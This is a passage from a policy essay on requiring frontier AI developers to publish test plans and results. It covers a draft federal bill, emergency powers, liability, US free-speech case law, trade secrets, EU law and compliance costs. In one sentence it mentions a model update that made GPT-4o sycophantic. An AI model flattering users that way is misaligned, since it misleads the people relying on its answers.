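It would be better to identify companies by how much they spend on AI, then apply the duty to their most capable models, regardless of how much computing power those models use. This could miss a small company that cheaply copied a leading model, so the regulator should be able to add a developer to the list if test results show its model is about as capable as the leading ones.

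The trigger for an update can fail in a similar way. FRONTIER's July text requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. A developer could argue that an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic changed the model's behaviour, not its deployment. The developer may never find a substantial modification if the law leaves the decision entirely to it, but people will stop reading the notices if every small update counts.

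A duty tied to a short list of events would be easier to enforce. A developer would have to publish a supplement when a model crosses one of the developer's thresholds, when a serious incident occurs, when the developer drops or replaces a planned test, or when the regulator asks for a supplement.

#### Answers and emergencies

Developers who must answer comments can easily give replies such as "we have carefully considered this point". They should be allowed to group similar comments, but should have to say whether they changed the test in response to each serious objection. A commenter who gets no real answer could complain to the regulator, which could order an extra test, as the European Chemicals Agency can.

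Developers also need to be able to fix a dangerous fault without consulting anyone. An exception for emergencies could let them act immediately and publish the change within a week. It should cover safety fixes but not new products, because otherwise a company could claim an emergency to launch sooner. FRONTIER's July text has a narrower exception for confidential releases. It lets a developer delay its public report for security reasons if it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the release.

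The government needs emergency powers too. Bullock mainly objects that in the June order, officials had to improvise with export controls and gave Anthropic no due process. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give the facts and main reasons in a final order, and the conditions for lifting the order in any order. This procedure is far better, though the list of catastrophic risks would still limit what the Secretary could do.

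#### Redactions and penalties

FRONTIER's 30-day review of a disputed redaction would take almost as long as two of Google's release cycles. A regulator could save time by deciding once a year, along with the test plan, which categories of material count as secret. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether the redacted paragraph fell into one of those categories.

Under the July text, a developer that broke the publication rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day, because each day would count as a separate violation. A framework 45 days late could cost up to $45 million. Large fines make sense for lateness, but if they also applied to errors, lawyers might remove anything informative from the document. The bill handles this risk fairly well by banning knowingly false statements in model reports and excusing statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

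Fines do not help when the required content is vague. Bullock calls xAI's framework bare-bones and sees no realistic way to use California's law to make xAI's framework as detailed as its competitors'. He also criticises an earlier draft by FRONTIER's two sponsors, which might have let a developer hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the auditor's advice. The July text requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when developers must take corrective action, so its effect would depend heavily on those rules.

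#### Developers who report bad results

In November 2026, non-profit groups sued companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, claiming that the companies were knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026)). A published test result could help prove that a developer knew of a danger, which would strengthen developers' incentive not to test thoroughly.

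California's *SB 53* reduces this problem for confidential reports by exempting reports of incidents and internal risks from public-records requests. For public results, legislators could adapt Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident as proof that the owner was negligent beforehand. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a new test or safeguard as proof that a developer had been negligent before adding it, but leave developers liable for harm they knew about and ignored.

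Legal protection can also go too far. FRONTIER's July text shields outside assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to become assessors, but it would leave victims with little legal recourse against a careless one.

Employees who find a bad result also need protection. According to Bullock, the earlier draft covered only those who reported a violation of federal law, so someone who reported a dangerous but legal experiment could still have lost their job.

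### A separate duty for the regulator

While the duties above would fall on developers, the regulator should have to consult every year on the common list of risks and publish it before developers write their plans. If it published the list by 1 October, developers could use it in the plans they put out for comment in January.

The two duties should depend on each other no more than necessary. Regulators often miss deadlines, as the EPA has with chemicals, so the old list should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Between reviews, the regulator could add an urgent risk for six months and take comments during that time. It could have added cyberattacks this way in April 2026 if they had not already been on the list.

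A regulator that publishes its own list isn't forcing anyone else to speak, so this part of the law is unlikely to raise a free-speech problem. The part that tells developers what to publish is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three standards courts use to judge such laws.

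- Under strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. It usually loses.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the government needs a substantial interest. The law must directly advance that interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* standard is the easiest for the government. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

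The last standard comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to disclose that possibility. Judges disagree about whether the standard applies only to misleading advertising or to factual disclosures more generally.

Courts also disagree about what is uncontroversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines. But courts have rejected compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about AI, so a law that made developers print a warning of catastrophe would probably be hard to defend in court.

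#### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

In 2024, X, formerly Twitter, persuaded the Ninth Circuit to block the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the requirement made companies take positions on politically charged subjects using the state's categories. However, the court suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

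In another case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that companies had to "opine on" whether children might see harmful content. This case is closer to AI evaluation, since a risk assessment is partly an opinion. But the California law was about harmful speech by other people, which made the judges worry about censorship. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus raises that worry less, though testing it for political manipulation might raise it just as much.

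#### xAI's lawsuit

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they could help customers compare models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

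xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win but worries that repeated lawsuits could keep switching disclosure laws off and on. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, also backs the state. It argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply with AB 2013, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law.

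The federal government may also challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws (Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, 2026). xAI sued Colorado that April over its law on AI discrimination, and the department joined the case two weeks later (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). A federal disclosure law would avoid these federal challenges, but the First Amendment would still apply to it.

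#### The ruling on climate disclosure

The most useful guide for an AI law is a case about climate disclosure. On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws that require large companies to publish information about climate change (WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026)). The panel treated three kinds of disclosure differently.

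The panel allowed California to make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It considered those reports factual commercial speech that matters to investors, and the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. But the panel held that the state probably could not make companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, because companies don't control those emissions and the link to investors' decisions is too weak.

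The panel also thought that requiring reports on climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The panel saw these as subjective judgements on a politically contested issue.

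An AI developer's test results look more like a company's figures for its own emissions than like a forecast, because the developer ran the test, has the numbers, and sells the product tested. In *Stolfi*, an earlier case about drug prices, the Ninth Circuit likewise treated product-specific economic information about drugs on the market as commercial speech (*Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025)).

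A company could reasonably reply that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on whether it helps with biological weapons, so the results have little to do with buying it. The state could answer that businesses building on the model, and investors who could lose money after a disaster, would want to know the results. This answer would be weaker for models a company uses only internally, since nobody can buy them.

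The state would also need evidence. The panel accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting had reduced companies' own emissions by 7% to 8%. It rejected California's claim to be preventing misleading speech, because the record did not support that claim. Before passing an AI law, a legislature could add to the record research such as Zhu's on unannounced changes to frameworks.

The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change it. It also leaves the first law at risk, because a lower court must decide whether the emissions rules that survived can stand without the part that failed. An AI law should put its factual requirements in a separate section and state that they remain in force if a court strikes down the rest.

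#### Safer wording

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect the disclosures to the product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. Applied to a test plan and its results, their advice might look like this:

| Subject | Safer to require | Riskier to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | The list the developer uses | Its opinion on whether every risk on the state's list is serious |
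| Test design | The number of participants, the baseline and the scoring | A statement that the test is adequate |
| Threshold | The figure the developer has adopted | Its view of how much risk society should accept |
| Result | The success rates and the interval | The chance that the model will cause a disaster |
| Changes | The old and new wording, with dates | A public justification |
| Misuse | Cases the developer found on its own service | A forecast of what attackers will do |

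The right-hand column includes some useful information, such as why a developer left out a risk. California's law already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and a company could challenge that requirement. A legislature that wants reasons could require developers to publish any written criteria they already use, as OpenAI did with its five criteria. Some developers might then stop writing their reasons down, so the regulator should also be able to ask for them in private. That is still compelled speech, but it doesn't make the company argue with its critics in public.

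A law that regulates what companies do may be safer in court than one that makes them explain themselves. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that California could limit emissions instead of making companies talk about them. A law that required developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would mainly regulate conduct rather than speech. Companies that fight disclosure laws could therefore end up with stricter rules on their conduct.

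### Trade secrets, and the position in Europe

xAI also calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, so publishing information about them takes its property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but expects the argument to matter beyond this case.

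The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that the government could disclose a company's pesticide data if the company knew this was possible when it submitted the data. If the government had promised confidentiality, the company could have a claim for compensation. In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

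Legislators should therefore state in advance exactly what developers will have to publish, and apply the rule only to future tests. They should also avoid requiring developers to publish detailed methods, such as the prompts that get the best performance from a model.

Companies in the EU can invoke freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but courts there weigh these rights against the public interest and have no equivalent of American strict scrutiny. In November 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation under the Digital Services Act, whose duties include publishing a register of advertisements. The court found the law's interference with Amazon's rights justified. The EU's directive on trade secrets also allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest.

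A European duty still has to be proportionate, so a court could strike down a demand for every prompt and answer key. But the EU could probably require developers to publish their reasons for excluding a risk, and anyone in California could then read them.

### What the duty would cost

Critics say that disclosure rules would slow American companies down and help their competitors. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports that opponents of those laws predicted "massive costs". The executive order behind the Justice Department's task force is based on the view that a patchwork of state laws holds back innovation more than one light national standard would. That concern is a good reason for states to accept the same form, or for Congress to pass one law, but a weak reason to require no disclosure. Even the AEI, a generally pro-market think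 tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The closest official estimate comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In September 2024, it proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government every quarter, including on the results of their safety tests. It expected no more than 15 companies to spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. At $300 an hour, each company would pay about $100,000 a year. The bureau never finalised the rule.

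That estimate covers reporting but not public consultation. If consulting and answering comments made the duty 20 times as expensive, it would cost $2 million a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which most of California's duties begin, that is 0.4%. The companies releasing a model every few weeks are much larger, so the cost would be a smaller share of their revenue.

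Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than the paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, waiting 45 days for comments would postpone $450 million in revenue. The competitiveness objection is therefore a strong one to consulting on every model, but it has little force against a yearly plan, which does not delay any release.

Developers would also have to pay for any better tests that commenters persuaded them to run. The invented trial would need nearly 60 novices in each group, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 50%. That would roughly triple its cost, but it would still need far fewer novices than the 527 in the trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights.
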